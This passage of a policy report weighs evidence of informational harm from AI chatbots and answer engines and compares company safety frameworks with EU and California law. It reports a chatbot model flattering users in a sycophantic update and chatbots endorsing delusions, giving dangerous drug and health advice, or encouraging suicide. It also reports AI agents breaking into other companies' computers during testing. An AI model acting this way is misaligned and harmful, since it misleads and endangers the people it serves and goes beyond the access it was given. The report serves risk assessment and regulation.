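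State governments have also sued. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on the same day in October, after Florida sued in June. The eight states accuse OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe when it gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted with or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also complain about AI agents that broke into other companies' computers, which doesn't concern read-only systems. The eight states share lawyers, and their complaints have long passages in common, so the suits are closer to one investigation than to eight.

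### What can these cases prove?

A complaint presents one side's allegations. But a lawsuit can force a company to hand over complete chat logs, which may settle what the chatbot said. It is much harder to establish that the person would have lived if the chatbot had not said it.

About nine people in every 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are typical, about 108,000 of them will die by suicide in a year even if it has no effect on anyone, and some will have talked to it about their plans. A list of deaths that followed conversations with ChatGPT therefore can't show that it raises the suicide rate. But a 1% increase in the rate among its users would mean about 1,000 extra deaths a year, and 33 lawsuits couldn't show that either.

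The number of lawsuits is also a poor guide to whether the problem is growing. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) listed 12 coordinated cases in June, and there were 33 by December. Publicity and active law firms could explain much of that increase. Press reports have the same weakness. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes ChatGPT users who developed delusions, but individual stories don't include the total number of users among whom these cases occurred.

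Several of the suits describe conversations that went on for months, and OpenAI says its safeguards have been less reliable in long conversations. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break. These figures are reassuring about the typical teenager, but 2% could mean up to 20,000 of every million teenage users, and the average doesn't describe how they use it.

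OpenAI has introduced parental controls, and *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that adults would be able to name a trusted contact. But *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reports on a test in which parents received no alert.

### Wrong answers about health

The example of the two medicines closely resembles claims made in court. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student, blames ChatGPT for his overdose. They say that on the day he overdosed, it recommended combining Xanax, a sedative, with kratom, a plant-based drug.

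In another suit, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the epilepsy medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A Florida pastor who is also suing OpenAI says ChatGPT's advice led him to put off seeing a doctor until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

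In these three cases, someone noticed the harm and connected it to a chatbot, which is less likely when the advice appears in a summary above search results. In January 2026, the Guardian published an investigation of health advice in Google's AI Overviews. According to Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'*, one summary contained advice for people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and said that following it could be really dangerous. People with this cancer often lose weight and need plenty of calories to stay strong enough for treatment.

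Another summary answered a question about normal liver test results with a mass of numbers. It didn't explain that the normal range depends on things like age and sex, so someone with a worrying result might have concluded they were healthy. Google responded that it works "to make broad improvements".

The Guardian's investigation shows that Google gave dangerous advice to people who might well have followed it, but not how many people saw these summaries or whether any of them were harmed. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, identifies a risk, saying that such errors "could worsen health outcomes or increase mortality". If a patient ate too little fat because of a summary and became too weak for treatment, the family would probably blame the cancer. Harm from wrong health answers could therefore be fairly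 common and still leave almost no record.

### People who were helped

Benefits are even less likely than harms to be recorded. Someone who calls a helpline because ChatGPT suggested it, or sees a doctor in time, has no reason to sue anyone and rarely makes the news. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct suicidal users to crisis helplines. If one in a thousand of the 1.2 million people a week in its 2025 estimate called one as a result, that would be 1,200 people a week. That rate is invented, and the true one could be much higher or close to zero.

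The best evidence of benefit comes from the controlled experiments described earlier, in which chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories and informed people about politics as well as internet search did. But personal advice from GPT-4o made no lasting difference to well-being. These experiments recruited members of the general public, so they are weak evidence of how chatbots affect people in a crisis.

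ChatGPT may therefore prevent more suicides than it contributes to, and the lawsuits would look much the same if it did. That wouldn't excuse a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to die, but it matters to anyone deciding whether to restrict all conversations about suicide or only improve them.

### Has a chatbot caused a mass-casualty event?

Victims of two mass shootings have sued OpenAI. Families brought seven suits after a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Michigan Public (2026) reports that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning", and that the families accuse the company of failing to tell the authorities. They also say the version of ChatGPT the shooter used was dangerously defective.

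In the other case, a woman alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it couldn't have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Neither case establishes that a chatbot's answers caused a mass shooting. People carried out such attacks long before chatbots existed, and part of the Tumbler Ridge complaint is about what OpenAI's staff did with a warning rather than what ChatGPT said. These cases also don't involve the danger that worries developers most, a chatbot that teaches someone to make a biological weapon. The absence of such an attack is only weak evidence that the risk is low, because an event with a 1% chance each year would probably not have happened yet.

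The evidence of severe harm to individuals is stronger. The lawsuits are unproven, but Sharma and colleagues independently found users who had acted on delusions that a chatbot endorsed, and OpenAI admits that its models have sometimes responded badly to people in crisis. Chatbots have probably contributed to some deaths, though nobody can say how many.

Widespread mild harm is the hardest to assess. The sycophantic update shows that a fault can reach a very large audience. Sharma and colleagues found that at least a moderate risk of distortion was fairly common in conversations about personal matters, but signs of actual distortion were much rarer. Mild harms such as a slightly worse diet, a needless break-up or a slightly more slanted view of politics, though, rarely appear in chat logs or lead to lawsuits. To detect them, researchers would have to follow large groups of people, including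 some who don't use chatbots, for months or years.

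## How do current safety frameworks and laws treat informational harm?

The largest AI companies count a chatbot that helps someone make a biological weapon among their gravest risks, even if it can only answer questions. Their safety policies give much less space to a chatbot that misleads or sways large numbers of people. European law goes further by requiring OpenAI, from about the end of 2026, to assess ChatGPT's effects on elections, public health and mental well-being. California's main law on advanced AI does not cover most of those effects.

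### What triggers each rule

The security schemes described earlier are mostly based on access. AI companies' own policies are based on capability, meaning what a model could do, or help someone do, without safeguards. The main policies are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Some laws depend on reach, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, whose strictest parts apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Other rules depend on the type of use, such as the ban on manipulative techniques in the EU's AI Act.

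| Rule | Main trigger | Does it cover influence on what people believe or do? |
|---|---|---|
| Access-based security schemes | Access | Rarely |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Capability | Not since April 2025 |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | Capability | Yes, on an exploratory basis |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Capability, with access and reliance for one threshold | No |
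| EU Code of Practice | Capability | Yes, if the influence is strategic |
| EU AI Act's ban on manipulation | Type of use | Yes, if the technique is manipulative and the harm significant |
| EU Digital Services Act | Reach | Yes, including accidental effects |
| California's SB 53 | Capability and the size of a single incident | Hardly |

Suppose an answer engine has 100 million users in Europe. It runs on a small, cheap model, can't change any data, and is no better than its rivals at biology or persuasion. Its owner doesn't want to manipulate anyone. Of the rules in the table, only the Digital Services Act would impose extra duties because of the size of its audience alone.

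### Weapons advice needs no write access

OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a model that can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It defines novices as people with a basic technical background, and the help must go beyond what they could have done with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI tests whether a model can supply sensitive information about five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to the weapon's release. It also tests whether the model can use tools, for example to order materials, but the safeguards can be required even if the model can't.

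The other two companies have similar thresholds. Google's threshold covers help for people with low to medium resources, compared with what they could do in a world without generative AI. Anthropic's covers help for people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic says it will keep using access controls, rewards for people who find ways around its safeguards, and classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous content.

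OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, separates its two lowest tiers for weapons by what a model can tell people, and neither tier requires the model to change anything. In the lowest tier, a model is little better than a search engine. In the next tier, talking to the model is like talking to a specialist, and it can explain things that a non-specialist would struggle to find online.

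At higher risk levels, the companies consider what a model has access to, but they don't rank models by access alone. A model reaches OpenAI's top biological level if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat when connected to laboratory equipment.

The companies also treat good advice to a would-be poisoner as dangerous enough to hold back a release, even though the poisoner still has to trust it, buy the ingredients, do the laboratory work and decide to go through with the attack. They have, in effect, rejected the argument that an answer is safe because a human has to act on it.

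One reason to treat persuasion differently from weapons information is that a single user is enough for a weapons disaster, whereas a slightly slanted answer does little harm until it reaches a large audience. An attack also has a date, a place and victims. If the attacker had used a chatbot, investigators might find the conversation and compare it with what the attacker already knew. If they were investigating a change in vaccination rates or voting, they would have only statistics and would need to rule out many other explanations.

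There are practical reasons too. A company can test a model's knowledge of dangerous biology without anyone making a weapon, but a realistic test of persuasion has to try to change real people's minds. A model can also refuse to explain how to spread a disease without affecting most users. Persuasion is much harder to block because, in the experiments described earlier, models persuaded people mainly with facts and arguments, which users also want from them.

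These contrasts have exceptions. A false rumour can cause a discrete event, such as a bank run, by misleading many readers, and misleading one person may be enough if that person commands an army. The clear causation in the weapons case is also still hypothetical, since no known mass-casualty attack has followed from a chatbot's advice, while there is already evidence of people acting on delusions that a chatbot endorsed. But the possible losses from weapons are far greater. OpenAI estimates that a new pathogen of the most dangerous class could kill millions of people, with few defences available. That is a good reason to put weapons first, but it doesn't justify leaving out a threshold for persuasion.

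### Why did OpenAI drop persuasion?

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as a risk. A model would have reached the "Critical" level if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests, according to the text quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI removed the category on 15 April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would stop assessing models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people.

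OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion did not fit its criteria. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It tracks a capability only if the risk meets five tests:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a way for the capability to cause severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can show how close a model is to being able to cause it.
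- **Severe:** the harm would meet the definition above.
- **Net new:** people couldn't do the same thing, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy could prevent it.

OpenAI didn't specify which of these persuasion fails. It added that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole.

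The last test is the hardest for informational harm to pass. Suppose ChatGPT raised the suicide rate among its 1.2 billion weekly users by 3%. At the worldwide rate given earlier, this would cause about 3,200 extra deaths a year, enough to count as severe. But the deaths would be spread over the year, and OpenAI could correct the model once it found the problem. A risk like this could stay off the list even though the deaths are irreversible.

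There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's decision. Political persuasion looks much weaker outside the laboratory, and automated tests disagree about which models are the most persuasive. Testing a model before release also can't show who will use it for propaganda or how many people they will reach. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes AI-written social media posts that got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, and attributes the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. If distribution matters more than the text, monitoring how people use a model may reveal more than testing it beforehand.

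*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what OpenAI relies on instead. The company restricts the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigates misuse such as covert influence operations, and sets rules for its models' behaviour in its Model Spec. It also supports technical standards and state laws on labelling AI-made content.

Most of these measures target outsiders who misuse the product. If ChatGPT had a political slant that nobody intended, there would be no covert operation to find and no campaign to ban. Labels wouldn't help much either, because users already know they are reading an AI's answer. The remaining measure is the Model Spec, which only helps if the models follow it.

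*SpecEval*, a 2025 audit of 16 models from six companies, provides some evidence of how well models follow their developers' published rules. It used AI models to judge the answers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%, but it scored lower on some important rules, including the one against political manipulation. In the main results, each company's own model did the judging, so the audit would have missed any blind spot shared by the answering model and the judge. GPT-4.1 is also an old model now.

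Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, found OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive". He accepts that society has to respond to AI persuasion, but doesn't think this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. He also asked o3, an OpenAI model, and its answer described the reasoning as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category.

That recommendation points to the weakest part of OpenAI's explanation. The framework has a separate list of Research Categories for capabilities that fail the five tests but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI put nuclear weapons there, for instance, because it can't fully study them without classified information. So the fact that persuasion fails the tests explains why it is not a tracked risk, but not why it is also missing from the research list. To justify leaving it off both lists, OpenAI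 would have to believe that persuasion could not even contribute to severe harm, which is a much stronger claim than saying it fails the tests.

Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe took a milder view, telling Fortune that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or cover it in its other policies, instead of treating it as a core risk.

Ten days after dropping the persuasion category, OpenAI finished releasing the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. The old tests might well have missed this too, because they measured whether a model could change people's minds, and a flattering model mostly agrees with what people already think.

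### Did OpenAI change course in 2026?

OpenAI began covering manipulation as a risk again in May 2026, but only in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with laws in California and the EU. The framework defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference. OpenAI sets out three tiers of increasing danger for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory".

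Because manipulation has no tier, no level of manipulative ability triggers extra safeguards. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of the other three risks before release, but says monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand for manipulation. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for how it manages the most serious risks, and the framework still excludes persuasion.

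In August OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework as well. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was prompted by an unreleased model breaking into another company's systems during testing, and by a model called Astra that seemed close to OpenAI's critical level for cyberattacks. Both events concern what models can do to computers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) discusses monitoring, security and keeping models under control, but not persuasion.

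The 2025 version stayed in use for the time being. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied the company's existing cyber threshold to Astra and linked to the April 2025 framework. At the end of that month, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec in the autumn. The new version has five core values, two of which, honesty and supporting people's ability to make their own choices, bear directly on influence. But *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the document remains similar to the old one and has the same red lines. Because its rules are for how a model should behave, it also doesn't specify when OpenAI should delay a release.

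### Google's exploratory level

Of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, only Google has a threshold for manipulation in its main safety policy. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in conversations with people in particular high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Future of Life Institute (2025) included the threshold in a comparison of companies' policies in November 2025, before the current version of Google's policy (3.1, April 2026). Google warns that research on manipulation is at an early stage and that it may change the threshold considerably.

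The wording sets a high bar. A model that occasionally talks someone into a bad decision doesn't do so systematically, and a lasting shift of two points on a 100-point scale may not be substantial. In Google DeepMind's own experiments, manipulation worked differently across topics and countries, which suggests that a persuasive model might meet that bar in some contexts and not in others.

Google also classes manipulation as a form of misuse, in which someone exploits the model to harm others, so the category leaves out mistakes. For example, Google's AI summary said that people with pancreatic cancer should avoid fatty food. This would not count, however many patients read it, because nobody was using the model to deceive them. Google says its other responsibility practices deal with risks outside the framework.

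For each level, Google recommends how well companies should protect a model against theft. It argues that manipulation doesn't justify very expensive security, because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself against large-scale misuse. Google recommends the same security level for manipulation as for weapons and cyberattacks, so this is an argument against setting the level higher.

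The argument about speed holds only if someone notices a slow harm in time to react. Users noticed the flattery in OpenAI's update because it was so obvious, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. A subtle slant could last for years without anyone complaining. Google doesn't specify which social defences it means. It may mean competing news sources and fact-checkers, but they can't correct an answer that only one person has seen.

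Under its policy, Google considers the scope of a release only after a model has reached a critical level. It then weighs scope when judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, on the grounds that a small private release may be much less risky than a large public one. Below that level, Google treats the risk as acceptable however many people will use the model. A moderately persuasive model could therefore go to the 2.5 billion people who see AI Overviews without triggering anything in this policy.

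For weapons, Google has added a lower level that covers models which could cause significant but not severe harm. It has no such level for manipulation, where one would matter more because the main worry is moderate harm to each of a great many people.

Google also considers what other companies' models can already do. If a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own adds little risk. This is a sensible way to estimate the added risk of a single release, but over many releases it leads to the "boiling frog" problem described earlier.

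### Where Anthropic stands

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its developer didn't intend) in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research. None of them concerns persuasion. This version took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

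The policy addresses the worst outcomes, such as those that threaten humanity's existence or fundamentally destabilise global systems. Anthropic says it also considers other risks important, and deals with them through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations described in the previous section shows what such research can find, but no result from it would automatically hold back a model's release.

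The threshold for misaligned AI comes closest to grading systems by what they can access. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, so a chatbot that only answers questions would probably not meet it. Anthropic expects the threshold to matter first for AI systems working inside AI companies, where they could interfere with the training of later models.

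Like OpenAI, Anthropic deals with manipulation in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which lists harmful manipulation among the risks the company assesses. Manipulation was not on the list when Anthropic first announced the framework to comply with California's law. Both companies probably include it now because the EU's Code of Practice names manipulation and the California law doesn't.

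### Europe's rules on manipulation

Companies that sign the Code must assess four risks from their most advanced models: help with weapons, large cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. In April 2025, Fortune reported that members of the European Parliament feared the draft would make testing for disinformation voluntary. The final version, from July 2025, requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation. Signing is optional, but companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act.

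The Code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets can be large populations, such as an electorate, or a few people who make important decisions, such as a general who believes a false report. But "strategic" implies that someone, or perhaps the model itself, is pursuing an aim, so ordinary mistakes fall outside the definition.

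OpenAI has signed the Code, which requires measurable capability tiers, but its Frontier Governance Framework has none for manipulation. This omission seems hard to reconcile with the Code, although OpenAI could argue that the science isn't ready. Automated persuasion tests have produced conflicting results, which gives that argument some support.

The AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025. The ban applies when an AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to decide something they wouldn't otherwise have decided. This must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

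A company that told its chatbot to pretend to be in love with lonely users so that they would hand over their savings would very likely break the law, even if the chatbot had only a few users and could not touch their bank accounts. A chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a medicine by mistake would not, because an error is not a manipulative technique. Chatbots that flatter people because their training rewarded it fall between these two cases. The ban on manipulative techniques covers those that have a harmful effect even without a harmful aim, but a regulator would still have to establish that the flattery was manipulative and that the user would have decided differently without it. The lawsuits over ChatGPT show that this can be very hard to prove.

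Reach is also part of the Act's definition of systemic risk, the category that brings the strictest duties for developers of general-purpose models. A systemic risk must be specific to the most powerful models and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

In practice, the Act classifies models mainly by how much computation was used to train them. It presumes that a model belongs in this category if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can add other models, and may consider the number of users when it does. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU use it. Röttger and colleagues wrote their study of reach for the Commission partly because the Act uses the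 word "reach" without settling how to count it. A widely used model without advanced capabilities could still fall outside the category, since the definition ties systemic risk to those capabilities.

### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act applies to services, regardless of how capable their models are. Its strictest rules cover very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT, which had 159.1 million.

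The extra duties start four months after the Commission notifies a company, so OpenAI has until about the end of December 2026 to meet them. It will have to assess, at least once a year, how ChatGPT's design and use could affect matters such as:

- elections and public debate
- public health
- the protection of children
- people's physical and mental well-being
- fundamental rights

OpenAI must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds, pay for an independent audit every year, and give approved researchers access to data. The Commission can fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules.

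These duties address informational harm more directly than the companies' own policies do, because they don't require malicious intent or a single disaster. If ChatGPT gives voters the wrong registration deadline, that is a risk to elections even if it was a mistake. The same applies to poor medical advice and to conversations that feed a user's delusions. The Commission had already taken this view of search engines in March 2024, when it asked Google and Microsoft how they were managing the risks of generative AI in search, including false answers that could mislead voters. Google Search has been under the strictest rules since 2023, so they also cover its AI summaries.

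The law has weaknesses, though. OpenAI will write the first assessment of its own product, and the law sets no error rate above which a company has to withdraw a service. The extra duties depend on a service's number of users rather than the quality of its answers, so one with 44 million users and terrible medical advice has none of them. They also can't prevent harm while a service is still growing towards the threshold. A company with an established audience can release a new model to all of it in a weekend. The law does require a fresh assessment before a designated service launches a feature likely to have a critical impact, but OpenAI saw the flattering GPT-4o update as a routine improvement at the time.

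### California and Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of advanced AI to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic only if it could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

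If a chatbot gave the same fatal advice to 60 people in separate conversations, the developer could argue that these were 60 separate incidents. The advice would also have to fit one of the law's three categories: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks or serious crimes that an AI commits without meaningful human supervision; and an AI escaping the control of its developer or user. Wrong medical advice and election propaganda are not among them. The listed crimes include obtaining money by false pretences, so the law might cover an AI that defrauded people without supervision, but only if it took more than a billion dollars in one incident.

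SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. For weapons, this is a simple version of marginal risk, because a chatbot that repeats a chemistry textbook adds little to what a poisoner can already learn. The exclusion works badly for false answers, because their harm also depends on how many people see and trust them. A wrong dose on an obscure Facebook page may mislead a handful of people, while the same dose at the top of a search page may mislead thousands, even though both are public.

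OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses a similar test of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, though only as an example of severe harm. The death threshold is much lower than the thousands in the Preparedness Framework, but this makes little difference for scattered harm, since the deaths would still have to come from one incident.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates some conversations by type of use. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs. Operators must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring users to crisis services. If they know that a user is a child, they must also, at least every three hours, remind the child to take a break and repeat that the chatbot isn't human. These duties apply regardless of how many users the chatbot has or how capable its model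 is.

Congress has passed no equivalent of SB 53, but in June 2026 Anthropic proposed federal rules that would apply to its own models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the proposal names four catastrophic risks, none of which is influence on people's beliefs: biological weapons, large-scale discovery of software flaws, loss of control, and AI that automates its own development.

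Some federal proposals cover influence, but mainly where it endangers children or encourages violence. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors. As introduced, it would also make it a crime to knowingly or recklessly offer a chatbot that encourages suicide or imminent violence. It would not address chatbots that tell an adult the wrong drug dose or give a slanted account of an election.

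## How should informational harm count in risk tiers and deployment thresholds?

A system's reach and the subjects people ask it about are good reasons to examine it closely, but restricting it should also require evidence that its answers leave people worse off than what they would have used instead. Regulators, researchers and security teams have already proposed or tried most of the rules this would need.

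### Scoring influence as well as access

One option is to define access more broadly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts any channel through which a system can affect the outside world, including software tools and people who act on the system's output. By this definition, a read-only system can have a lot of access, so assessors need a way to measure how much its answers influence what people do.

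The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed a measure for AI models that drug companies use to support claims about a drug's safety or effectiveness. The measure has two parts, according to the law firm Troutman (2025). Model influence is how much of the evidence for a decision comes from the model. Decision consequence is how bad the outcome would be if the model were wrong.

BioSpace's *FDA's New AI Guidance Highlights Risks of Technology, Urges Early Sponsor Engagement* describes an example in which a model decides which drug trial participants go home for monitoring and which stay in hospital. The model's influence is rated high because nothing else affects the decision. The consequence of an error is rated high because someone wrongly sent home could have a life-threatening reaction without proper treatment nearby. Neither rating depends on whether the model can edit records.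 The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a nonbinding draft, but it shows that a regulator can grade a system by what people do with its output.

An international forum of medical device regulators has suggested a similar grid for medical software, which the FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* reproduces. Level IV is the highest:

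| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives care | Software informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software that only informs a doctor can't be rated above level II, even if the patient might die. A manufacturer therefore has a reason to describe its product as informing care rather than driving it, although a hurried doctor may follow the software's output either way.

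The owner of a public answer engine doesn't know what else a user read, whereas a drug company knows what other evidence it used. To measure the AI's influence, the owner would have to give some users the AI answer and others ordinary search results, then compare their decisions.

An organisation could also lower a system's influence score on paper by adding a human reviewer who almost always agrees with the system. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) proposes matching the amount of human oversight to the risk. But it also cites Green's argument that people can't do the checking that oversight policies expect of them, so these policies can make faulty systems look legitimate. An assessor could test a reviewer by inserting known errors into the system's answers and counting how many the reviewer catches.

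The way a scheme combines its scores can also cancel out the influence score. *Recursive Governance* (2026) uses this formula for AI agents:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is impact (up to 10), A is autonomy (up to 5) and T is a score for tools (up to 20). Agents that score below 15.2 are in the lowest tier. In the paper's example, a read-only agent with 60 tools, an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1 scores 9.2, which seems reasonable. But even with the maximum impact of 10, it would score only 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, so an agent with an autonomy of 1 can never leave the lowest tier, however much harm its answers could do.

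### Counting users

Reach thresholds are simpler because they require only a user count. The EU's Digital Services Act sets its threshold at 45 million monthly users, and companies report their own figures. ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox had all declared that they were above it, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

Deciding who counts as a user is less simple. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the figure of 159.1 million EU users for ChatGPT counts only people who used its search function. They think it is unsettled how far the strictest duties cover conversations without a web search.

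In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) trace part of the problem to the law's definition of a search engine's active users as people who submit a query and see information that the service has "indexed or presented". ChatGPT searches automatically for some prompts, 46% according to a figure they cite. If only searches count, a company near the threshold could lower its official user count by having its model answer more questions from what it learned in training, which might make the answers less accurate.

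A company could also supply one model to a hundred apps with a million users each. Counting users per model, as Röttger and colleagues propose, would prevent this, but the developer may not know how many people use more than one of the apps.

Reach thresholds can also be slow to take effect. Lorente and Gardhouse report that ChatGPT's search function averaged 120.4 million monthly EU users in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold. The Commission designated it 11 months later, and OpenAI then had four more months to comply.

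### Testing how persuasive a model is

Google has an exploratory capability threshold for manipulation, but its policy doesn't specify how many people a model would have to influence, or by how much. A threshold of "more persuasive than human experts" would be clearer, but AI models had already passed it in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, which covered 18,978 conversations. Leading models would probably all exceed it, so it wouldn't help a regulator tell them apart.

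A threshold also has to specify when to measure the effect. In those experiments, most of the models' effect faded within months, so the models would fail a five-point limit if tested immediately and pass it if tested later. Measuring behaviour would be more convincing than measuring opinions, but it could give a different ranking, since the two were not clearly linked in Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments.

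Akbulut and colleagues' manipulation studies are a possible template for testing this kind of harm. Participants exchanged at least five messages each way with the model and could then back their decision with money, for example by giving up part of a bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The researchers kept the stakes small for ethical reasons, but they regard small harms in such a test as a warning sign of larger harm to society. Nobody has yet established how well these tests predict harm outside the studies.

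Either companies or public bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, could run such trials. But whoever designs the trial can influence the result by choosing what to compare the model with. A company that wanted a low score could choose a very persuasive leaflet, similar to the information cards in the health studies.

A model can also score low by refusing to take part. In Dementaviciute and colleagues' automated tests, Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five honest persuasion tests, but in the bottom two on all three reliable manipulation tests. Developers can measure ability alone by testing a model before its final safety training. The researchers also advise regulators to ask which tasks a company used, what it told the model to do, and how it scored refusals.

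### Stricter standards for voting, medicine and emergencies

Assessors could also require higher accuracy on subjects where mistakes do the most harm. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes a higher tier for systems designed for or used in high-consequence fields, including aviation, biological design and "mass communication at scale". But people often ask general-purpose chatbots about medicine and voting, so the accuracy standard needs to apply to questions on high-harm subjects in any product.

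An assessor can check a chatbot's answers about voting against the deadlines and rules that election offices publish. A medicines regulator could do the same with approved doses, and doctors could write emergency scenarios with an agreed correct response. Nonprofits can run these tests too. Before the 2026 US midterms, one ran a test that counted errors that could mislead a voter separately from other mistakes, which makes its results more useful for setting a threshold.

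Companies could train their models on the test questions, so assessors would have to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly. A company also has to recognise which questions the standard covers. Someone who asks how to get rid of a sudden headache may be having a brain haemorrhage, but software that sorts questions by subject might not classify the question as an emergency.

### Releasing changes gradually

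Because a model update can reach every user at once, a company could release it to a small group first. Huang recommends this approach for an agent that changes computer settings. The agent applies a change to 5% of systems, checks the results and then extends it to the rest. It automatically reverses the change if the error rate exceeds 0.1%.

Suppose OpenAI had first given the flattering GPT-4o update to 5% of its 500 million users. If the update badly harmed one user in 100,000, it would have harmed about 250 people instead of 5,000. OpenAI could also have compared this group with the other 95% to check whether the update made things worse. Huang's fixed limit of 0.1% wouldn't work here, because answer engines already get more than that wrong, so the limit would have to apply to the difference between the groups.

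Only the company can run this kind of trial, and it has to measure more than user ratings. Users liked the flattering model, so their ratings alone would have supported a full release. A week's trial would also miss harm that takes months to appear. Urgent corrections should go to everyone immediately, without a trial.

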